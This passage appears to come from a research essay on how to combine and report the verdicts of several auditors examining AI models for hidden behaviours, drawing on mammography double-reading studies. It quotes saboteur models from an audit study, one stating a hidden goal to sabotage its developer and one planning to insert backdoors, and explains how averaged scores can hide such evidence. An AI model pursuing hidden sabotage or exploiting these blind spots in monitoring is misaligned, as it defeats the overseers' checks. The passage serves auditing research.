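Suppose each auditor has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, and their errors are independent. If the developer acts when either of two auditors flags a model, an affected model goes undetected only if both miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Sensitivity therefore rises to 0.91. Specificity falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because a clean model now passes only if both auditors clear it.

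If the developer acts only when both auditors flag the model, sensitivity is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and specificity is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. With three auditors and a majority vote, sensitivity is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.78, and the same calculation gives a specificity of 0.97. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 2,000 models, of which 5% are affected:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found, of 100 affected | False alarms, of 1,900 clean |
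|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 0.70 | 0.90 | 70 | 190 |
| Either of two | 0.91 | 0.81 | 91 | 361 |
| Both of two | 0.49 | 0.99 | 49 | 19 |
| Majority of three | 0.78 | 0.97 | 78 | 53 |

Only the majority vote beats a single auditor on both measures, but it takes 6,000 reads. Two auditors and an arbiter can get the same result with fewer. The two auditors read every model, and the arbiter reads only those on which they disagree, since a third vote can't change the majority when the first two agree. The first two disagree on 42% of affected models and 18% of clean ones, so the total is 4,384 reads. This assumes that the arbiter is as accurate on disputed models as on the rest, which is optimistic because disputed models are probably harder.

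If two auditors discuss their disagreements and settle on the right answer a share *w* of the time, their sensitivity is 0.49 + 0.42*w* and their specificity is 0.81 + 0.18*w*. If the auditor who is right always prevails, these are 0.91 and 0.99, better than any rule in the table. If the more confident auditor prevails and confidence is unrelated to being right, *w* is 0.5, and the pair does exactly as well as one auditor alone.

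### Shared errors reduce the gain

Auditors often make the same mistakes, as AI auditors built on similar models probably do. Suppose that on half the models, all the auditors give the same verdict because they rely on the same output, and that on the other half their errors are independent. Each auditor's own sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, but every combined figure moves halfway back towards that of a single auditor:

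| Rule | Independent errors | Shared verdicts on half the models |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 0.91, 0.81 | 0.81, 0.86 |
| Both of two | 0.49, 0.99 | 0.60, 0.95 |
| Majority of three | 0.78, 0.97 | 0.74, 0.94 |

Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity. When a flag from either auditor is enough for a positive verdict, shared errors halve both the gain in sensitivity and the loss of specificity.

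Auditors can share errors without conferring, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) treats the log-odds of recall as the sum of how readily the radiologist recalls women and how suspicious the case looks to every radiologist. Individual recall rates can't show how much suspiciousness varies between cases, so the study also uses the rates at which pairs of radiologists disagreed. An audit study likewise needs models that two or more auditors have examined before it can predict how well combining auditors' verdicts will work.

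*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026), the study of more than 400,000 women screened in England, provides real data on shared misses. Of these women, 6,856 had a cancer diagnosed at that screen, at the next one, or in between. The first reader missed 49% of them and the second missed 46%. If the readers' errors had been independent, both would have missed 23%, but both missed 43%. Adding the second reader therefore raised the share of these women flagged by at least one reader from 51% to only 57%, whereas with independent errors it would have risen to 77%. Some of the cancers were probably not yet visible, so extra readers would not have found them.

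The readers' false alarms also overlapped. At first screenings, both readers flagged 4,492 women who had no cancer diagnosis, when about 600 would be expected if their errors were independent. Requiring both readers to flag a case would still have removed many false alarms, but far fewer than expected under independence.

A majority vote can also reduce detection of the behaviours that are hardest to find. If each auditor has a 20% chance of finding a subtle behaviour, a majority of three finds it only 10% of the time, even if their errors are independent. At least one of the three finds it 49% of the time. An average sensitivity of 0.7 could easily include some behaviours this hard to find.

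### Double reading of mammograms

Many European screening programmes have two people read every mammogram, but the programmes differ in how they settle disagreements. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* reports that in the Netherlands, the second reader may review the mammogram again knowing the first reader's decision, the two may try to reach consensus, or an independent third reader may decide.

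*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers a year of routine data on 805,206 women from 33 English centres. The first reader flagged 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers flagged 6.19%. After arbitration, the centres recalled 4.08%, fewer than the first reader alone would have. The second reader alone had flagged 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers detected. These tended to be smaller and less advanced than the others, so finding them may have been less valuable.

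Without arbitration, the flags a second reader adds are less reliable than the first reader's. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second radiologist's flags on 99,013 screens caught 82 more cancers and added 530 false alarms. That is 6.5 false alarms for each additional cancer, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first radiologist flagged.

In Norway, radiologists settle disagreements about mammograms by discussion. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women whose mammograms two radiologists had scored independently. If either saw anything suspicious, the two discussed the case, and they could call in a third. Among women flagged by only one radiologist, 697 were recalled after discussion and found to have cancer. Another 97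 were not recalled and were diagnosed with cancer within two years, before their next screen. On these figures, the discussion reached the right decision for 88% of the women with cancer, so *w* was well above 0.5. If cancers found at the next screen also count as misses, the figure is 67%, though some of those cancers may not have been visible earlier.

#### An AI second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested arbitration when one of the first two readers is an AI. They took the original decisions on 50,000 women at two London centres, of whom 45,602 were eligible, and replaced the second human reader's decisions with those of a Google system. Pairs drawn from 22 human readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules.

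| First two readers | Stage | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Either flags | 55.7% | 91.3% |
| Two people | After arbitration | 48.0% | 96.5% |
| Person and AI | Either flags | 65.4% | 88.2% |
| Person and AI | After arbitration | 49.2% | 96.8% |

Sensitivity is low because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The AI had flagged many of these, but the arbitrators overruled most of those flags, and nearly all of the AI's extra sensitivity was lost. For cancers found at the next screening round, sensitivity with the AI fell from 34% before arbitration to 8% after it. The final results were about as good as with two people and took an estimated 40% less reading time, even though the AI increased the number of arbitrations by 53%.

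An audit that adds an AI auditor could lose the benefit of doing so in the same way. The developer should therefore measure accuracy before and after arbitration. If it measures only the final verdicts, it may conclude that the AI found nothing new when people had dismissed its findings.

### Ten reports and one right answer

A developer can also combine many runs of the same AI auditor. The investigator agent that Bricken and colleagues built at Anthropic solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of single runs. When another agent pooled the findings of parallel runs, the success rate was 42%. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes on the work, the pooling agent started with ten randomly chosen reports. Each run took three to eight hours.

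If ten independent runs each have a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.87¹⁰ = 75%.

The pooling agent succeeded much less often than that. If these figures describe the reports it received, in at least 33% of attempts it had a correct report and still gave the wrong answer. An agent that always recognized a correct report would have needed only four runs to reach a 43% success rate.

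Finding the right answer among the reports is a separate task, because a wrong report can be just as confident and detailed as a right one. On average, only 1.3 of the ten reports would be right, and the chance that six or more are right is less than one in a thousand, so a majority vote would not help. Choosing the most common answer works only if the wrong answers differ from one another. This agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so several runs could easily have made the same mistake.

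Pooling, unlike voting, can also combine partial evidence from several reports. Boyer describes the target as having 53 biases, such as always preferring recipes with chocolate, and the agent had to find their common cause. One report might contain a few of these biases and another a few more, with the cause apparent only from both. Some of the pooled successes may therefore have come from sets of reports in which no single report was right.

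The best way to choose between reports is to test their claims on the model. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by checking the target's behaviour. A pooling agent can do the same with each report's main claim, which should take much less time than another full investigation. A claim about an underlying objective is harder to confirm than one about a single habit, but it should still predict how the model will behave in new situations.

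People can face this selection problem too. Another Anthropic agent, which searched for any concerning behaviour, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review its conversations. Boyer reports that the agent made two attempts with each of 255 starting instructions and that a filter kept the 60 most concerning conversations. The agent's success in practice depends on whether the reviewer recognizes the important conversations among them.

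### Averages that hide rare evidence

Evidence can also be lost when a single agent summarizes its own work. In the January 2026 saboteur audit by Treutlein and colleagues, the automated agent's summaries and averages revealed only the saboteur trained to do as much damage as possible, while the human found the other two by reading individual conversations. In one conversation, one of them wrote in its reasoning that "my actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic", but frequent milder misbehaviour by all five models seems to have obscured such statements in the averages.

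Rare evidence changes an average very little. Suppose an agent scores 400 conversations with a saboteur from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Four contain clear sabotage and score 9, and the other 396 average 2, so the average is 2.07. A harmless but erratic model with an average of 2.3 would look more suspicious, although none of its conversations contains sabotage.

Averages work better when ordinary misbehaviour is rare. Treutlein and colleagues found that the agent alone would have caught all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less than the two benign models in the test. An auditor can't count on having such a well-behaved model for comparison, so a summary should always include the highest-scoring conversations as well as the average. It should also rank conversations on more than one measure. In this audit,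 the human found many of the incriminating conversations by looking at those that scored high for bizarre behaviour.

If a scorer wrongly gives high scores to 1% of harmless conversations, automatically flagging any model with at least one high-scoring conversation among 400 would flag 98% of clean models. Instead, the auditor should read the high-scoring conversations and then look for confirming evidence. The human auditor did this with a benign model that had written a false report while acting as a monitor. The report was a worrying sign, but the auditor couldn't confirm any further clear sabotage.

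This result comes from one human auditor, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so we don't know how much results vary between auditors. Another auditor might have read different conversations in the two hours allowed, or treated the false report as decisive. Measuring this variation would take fairly little work, because other people could audit the same stored conversations.

### Recording verdicts before discussion

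Each auditor should record a verdict before learning anyone else's. Otherwise, the second verdict partly repeats the first. If auditor B adopts auditor A's verdict on half the models, the chance that at least one of them flags an affected model falls from 91% to about 81%, as it does when auditors share errors.

Radiologists influence one another in this way. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data on 1,119,191 women to compare centres where the second reader could see the first reader's decision with centres where the second reader could not. When the first reader had flagged a woman at her first screening, the second reader also flagged her 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had not flagged her, hiding the decision made almost no difference.

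The extra agreement matters because most centres arbitrated only disagreements, so a woman whom both readers flagged could be recalled without a third opinion. Hiding the first reader's decision from the second was associated with fewer recalls and no clear change in cancer detection. However, the centres may have differed in other ways, since first readers also flagged fewer women at centres where the second reader could not see their decisions.

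A first reader's opinion may influence the second reader more when the first reader is more senior. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied Scottish data on 83,265 screens in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, and found that second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. The researchers couldn't tell which second readers had looked at the first opinion, and they found no measurable harm to cancer detection. Similarly, a junior auditor could easily defer to a well-known researcher, and auditors may also accept an AI's draft with little change.

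People can also be more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first opinions from either an AI or another radiologist. Their odds of correcting a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Telling them the source increased corrections from 13.6% to 19.1% of cases. But they also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct flags, and their final accuracy was lower with the AI because its first opinions included more false alarms.

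*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a sequence that audits could copy. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist or the AI rated a case suspicious enough, it went to a consensus meeting, where the AI's result was available. In an audit, each auditor would first submit a probability, a hypothesis and the supporting evidence, with no later edits allowed. An AI auditor's prompt should not include other auditors' reports until it has submitted its own.

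After the discussion, the auditors record a second verdict and what changed their minds. Researchers can use the first verdicts to measure agreement and to calculate the result every other combining rule would have produced. They can estimate *w* directly by comparing the first and second verdicts on planted-behaviour models and clean ones.

### When one dissent should reopen the case

A majority vote among three auditors clears any model that only one of them flags. If 5% of models are affected and the auditors' errors are independent, such a model still has a 3.9% chance of being affected, using the sensitivity and specificity above. That is about 20 times the 0.2% chance for a model that all three auditors clear.

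In Norway, Martiniussen and colleagues found that women whose cases were dismissed after discussion had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer appearing before the next screen, compared with women neither radiologist had flagged. The absolute risk was still small, at 0.4%, and most dismissals were correct.

Fully investigating every flag raised by only one auditor would take a lot of work. Among the 2,000 models in the first table, 481 would have exactly one flag from three auditors, and only 19 of those would be affected. A short attempt to reproduce the evidence can rule out many of the other 462.

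The evidence behind a flag matters more than the number of votes against it. Warren and colleagues examined 84 of the AI's correct flags that people had overruled. In 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, but in 36 it had marked the wrong place, which gave the arbitrators reason to doubt it. Similarly, an auditor may correctly flag an affected model but do so because they misread a feature. Outvoting that auditor is reasonable if everyone examined the same evidence and the others can explain it, or if a prediction from the auditor's hypothesis fails when tested.

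A lone dissent should start a new investigation if it rests on something the other auditors never saw, such as a response to a prompt that only one of them tried. The others cleared the model without that evidence, so their verdicts do little to rebut it. The case for investigating is stronger if the response can be reproduced, or if the suspected behaviour would be very harmful or hard to find. In the saboteur audit, for example, the model openly stated its goal in only a few conversations, so a vote across conversations would have cleared it.

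A fresh auditor should run the new investigation, knowing the claim and the evidence but not how the others voted. The auditor can repeat the decisive prompt many times on the suspect model and on the model it was trained from. If both respond the same way, the response isn't evidence of a newly trained behaviour, though it may still be a problem. If only the suspect model shows the behaviour, the developer should act on it even if every other auditor cleared the model.

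## Reporting auditor variation

Most readers of an audit report can't repeat the audit, so they rely on the report to learn how much the verdict depended on the auditor. Reports on AI evaluations often leave this out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on leading AI systems, published by developers and outside organizations between 2023 and 2025. Twelve gave some account of the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background, such as previous evaluations. Seven gave the auditors' resources, such as model access, computing power and time. Three explained how people were selected or disclosed conflicts of interest, but mostly for those who served as a human comparison group rather than for the auditors. No report stated what change to the system would make its results out of date.

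### The 2011 guidelines

Medical researchers have a standard list of what to report. Kottner, Audigé and colleagues proposed the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies in 2011, and the *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) sets out their 15 items. The items that matter most for audits are:

| Guideline item | What an audit report should give |
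|---|---|
| Population of raters (item 4) | The auditors the result is meant to cover, and whether the analysis treats them as random or fixed |
| Sample size and sampling (6, 7) | How the researchers chose the auditors and models, and why they chose those numbers |
| Rating process (8) | Tools, time or token budget, gaps between reads, and what auditors knew about the models and the share affected |
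| Independence (9) | Whether auditors could see one another's work, and whether AI auditors kept any memory between reads |
| Actual numbers (11) | Auditors, models and reads per model, including reads that someone abandoned or that crashed |
| Characteristics of raters and subjects (12) | For people, their experience and training with the tools; for AI auditors, the exact model version, prompt, scaffold and settings; for the audited models, the share affected |
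| Estimates with uncertainty (13) | Agreement and its confidence interval |
| Detailed results (15) | Every verdict, by auditor and model |

The guidelines cover agreement but not accuracy, so a report could follow all 15 items and still omit how often the auditors were right. Where the truth is known, an audit report also needs each auditor's sensitivity and specificity, along with the averages. If auditors write hypotheses in their own words, it needs the grader's error rates too. For auditors who may not want to be identified, Staufer and colleagues suggest reporting their backgrounds in anonymous, aggregated form.

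Researchers have to settle several of these items before they collect data. Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies*, describe a student who asked for statistical help too late. Two raters had examined 2,625 stains in sections of coronary arteries, and a third had assessed scans taken inside the same arteries. The third rater's measurements differed systematically from the others', but nobody else had read the scans, so the cause could have been the rater or the method. The stains also came from only five vessels in three patients. As far as Gerke and colleagues know, the agreement analysis was never published. An audit would have the same problems if one person rated thousands of features from one model and another person used a different tool.

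An update to the guidelines is in progress. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a review of recent methods that will inform the update. The review excludes data on the reliability of automated systems, so researchers who use AI auditors will probably still have to add their own items.

### What multi-reader studies left out

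Radiologists have used multi-reader studies for decades, yet their reports often omit basic facts. Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, reviewed 51 such studies and counted those in which each item was missing or unclear:

| Missing or unclear | Studies, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Distribution of confidence scores | 48 |
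| Whether readers knew the share of cases with the disease | 28 |
| ROC curve | 21 |
| Whether the order of cases changed between readings | 14 |
| Results for individual readers | 13 |
| Readers' experience | 11 |
| Whether readers had specific training in interpreting the images | 6 |
| Number of patients with the disease | 5 |

Only six studies reported that readers had practised using the confidence scale. In 47 studies, every reader read every case under every condition, but 23 of these did not report this explicitly, so the reviewers had to infer it.

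Some of these gaps affect the conclusions directly. Readers who expect many cases of disease may search harder or flag more, so a sensitivity figure is hard to interpret without knowing what they expected. Without individual results, nobody can tell how much readers differed or whether one of them produced the whole effect. In 11 studies, the reviewers couldn't tell whether a significant difference might have come from a single reader or patient. In 16 studies, researchers presented a non-significant difference as evidence that two methods were equivalent, although a small study can easily miss a large difference.

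The studies are now more than a decade old, and reporting may have improved since. But the reviewers found these studies because they cited statistical methods papers, so they may have been better than average for their time.

### A checklist for feature explanations

The closest thing to a reporting standard in interpretability comes from van der Ben and colleagues, whose July 2026 study found that scores for feature explanations depended heavily on arbitrary choices. Their checklist has five fields:

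- **Corpus:** the name, size and subject matter of the text collection.
- **Sampling:** how many texts that activate the feature the researchers used, and how they selected them.
- **Draws:** the number of independent random draws, with an acknowledgement if there was only one.
- **Explainer:** the name and version of the language model that wrote the explanations.
- **Stability:** at least one measure of how consistent the scores were.

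To fill in the last field, they propose a stability check in which researchers repeat the evaluation several times and change one factor, preferably the random draw of texts. The intraclass correlation of the scores should be at least 0.5. Researchers also compare the highest-scoring features from each pair of runs. The overlap between the two lists, which is the number of features on both divided by the number on either, should be at least twice what random selection would give.

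The overlap threshold is very low. With 240 features and lists of ten, random selection gives an expected overlap of about 10/470, or 2.1%. Two lists that share one feature have an overlap of 1/19, or 5.3%, which is 2.5 times the chance level, so they would pass even though the other nine features on each list were different. Van der Ben and colleagues describe passing as a minimum condition, and researchers who plan to investigate the top ten features should require much more overlap.

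The checklist also has no field for the scorer, although a stranger would need to know which language model graded the explanations.

The checklist omits much more when auditors judge whole models. An explainer gets ten texts and writes a sentence, while an auditor has tools, a budget and a choice of what to examine. The checklist doesn't cover any of these, nor does it cover blinding, clean models or differences between human auditors. The stability check measures consistency, not correctness, and would be expensive to run on whole audits. Studies of AI auditors can still apply the basic idea by repeating some of the reads and publishing how often the verdict changed.

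### One audit, two paragraphs

Audit results often appear as a single percentage. Bricken and colleagues announced their investigator agent with the sentence "our agent wins 42% of the time". This figure came from pooling many runs, but a reader could easily take it as the success rate of a single run, which was only 13%.

An invented audit shows how much such a sentence can hide. A short report might read:

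> We tested the feature list on models trained to weaken security checks in code. The tool found the behaviour in 60% of runs.

A full report of the same audit might read:

> Four AI auditors looked for models that weaken security checks in code. Each auditor used the most capable model available to us from a different developer. The appendix gives the exact versions, prompts and settings. Of the 20 target models, 10 had the behaviour and 10 did not. The auditors knew what to look for but not how many models had it. Each auditor read every model once with chat alone and once with a feature list added, and gave a yes or no verdict each time. Each read had 25,000 tokens and no memory of other reads. With the feature list, the auditors flagged 60% of affected models (95% interval 28% to 92%) and 15% of clean ones. With chat alone, they flagged 50% and 10%. The gain in sensitivity was 10 points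 (−14 to 34). These intervals treat both auditors and models as random. With the list, pairs of auditors agreed on 72% of models, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.40 (0.1 to 0.7, allowing only for the choice of models). Each auditor also repeated its reads of five randomly chosen models with the list, and 17 of the 20 repeated verdicts matched the originals.

The report would also include every verdict. Models 1 to 10 have the behaviour, 11 to 20 are clean, and the numbers in the cells are the models that each auditor flagged:

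| Auditor | Affected, chat alone | Affected, with list | Clean, chat alone | Clean, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–4, 6, 8 | 1–9 | 11, 13 | 11–14 |
| B | 1–4, 6, 8 | 1–6 | 11 | 11 |
| C | 1–4, 8 | 1–4, 7 | 15 | 12 |
| D | 1–3 | 1–3, 5 | none | none |

The short version attributes the whole 60% to the tool, but the same auditors flagged half the affected models without it. The full version doesn't establish whether the list helps auditors in general, because the interval for the gain includes both zero and 30 points.

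Auditor A had a sensitivity of 90%, compared with 40% to 60% for the others with the list, but also flagged four of the ten clean models. The average of sensitivity and specificity is 75% for both A and B, so A may simply need less evidence before raising a flag. A developer who saw only the sensitivities would probably choose A.

The table also shows which results to investigate next. Nobody flagged model 5 with chat alone, but three auditors did with the list. B and C flagged model 8 with chat alone but cleared it with the list. The list may have misled them, or the difference may be chance, since each auditor read the model only once under each condition. Their logs might show which explanation is right.

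A developer needs the specificity as well as the 60% figure to estimate what a flag or a clearance would mean in practice. If 5% of ordinary models had this behaviour and the average rates held, about five out of six flags from one auditor using the list would be false alarms. A clearance would lower the chance that a model had the behaviour from 5% to about 2.4%.

Even the full report doesn't show whether the auditors would have noticed the behaviour unprompted, because they knew which behaviour to look for. The results also don't apply to other behaviours or to human auditors.

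### Audits with only one auditor

An audit by one person can still provide useful evidence, but the report should give the number of auditors next to the main result, not in a list of limitations at the end. For example, it could state that "one auditor using the feature list flagged 8 of 40 models", because "the feature list flagged 8 of 40 models" suggests that anyone would have got the same result.

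The saboteur audit by Treutlein and colleagues is a good example of disclosure. They name the human auditor, Sam Bowman, a co-author of the study, and report his time limit and the probabilities he assigned to the models. They also report evidence he missed. When given the words "The next time I'm deployed" to continue, one of the saboteurs wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

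Bowman correctly classified all five models, three saboteurs and two benign models. Even if these were random samples of such models, the results would be compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 29% and a specificity as low as 16% for Bowman, and these limits don't apply to other auditors.

#### Releasing the evidence

Other auditors can supply the missing reads later if the researchers publish what the first auditor saw. Pilditch and colleagues list what others need to re-examine an analysis of AI transcripts: the transcripts themselves, the rule for selecting runs, the configuration and judge settings, any custom code, the stored results, and software and model versions where available. They warn that running the same AI judges again may produce different labels, so the original answers are worth keeping too. For an interpretability audit, researchers should also publish the raw tool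 outputs, such as feature lists and steered replies. They should put the auditor's notes and verdicts in a separate file so that new auditors can read the evidence without seeing them.

Stored outputs, like a fixed packet, limit other auditors to evidence already collected, so they also need the model and the tools to investigate freely. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, auditing agent and evaluation framework, and published the success rate for every model under every tool condition. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore run a second auditor on the same cases and compare the results. A developer that can't release a model could give a few outside auditors access instead.

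#### A second read of a random subset

The most direct remedy is to have a second auditor examine a random sample of the models without knowing the first auditor's verdicts. If the second auditor rechecks only the difficult models, agreement will look worse than it is, and if only the obvious ones, better.

When flags are rare, it helps to sample flagged and cleared models separately. Suppose the first auditor flagged 8 of 40 models and a second auditor has time to read only 16. A simple random sample would include only about three flagged models, so the second auditor could instead read all 8 flagged models and a random 8 of the 32 cleared ones, counting each of those cleared models as four. If the second auditor confirms 6 of the flags and 7 of the clearances, estimated agreement is (6 + 7 × 4)/40 = 85%. The one new flag suggests that the second auditor would have flagged about 4 of the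 32 models that the first cleared. With only eight clearances rechecked, the number could be as high as 17, but even this rough estimate is more informative to a developer than a single set of verdicts.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes a collection of test tasks for AI agents, includes a partial second read of this kind. An AI auditor based on Gemini 3 Flash accepted each task, rejected it or marked it as unsure. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged 74 of the tasks with the same program, and the two agreed on 66 (89%, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 94%), for a kappa of 0.75. When the researchers counted only whether each auditor accepted the task, five disagreements remained, mostly tasks that Claude accepted and Gemini rejected. Gemini was apparently stricter, so a collection that relied on Claude would have included a few more tasks. Which auditor was right about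 the disputed tasks can't be determined from this comparison.

Auditors can also use a subset of models to measure within-auditor variation. Gerke and colleagues describe a design in which one of two observers, chosen at random for each case, measures it twice and the other measures it once. Two AI auditors could follow this design, with three reads per model, to measure both within-auditor and between-auditor variation on the same subset.
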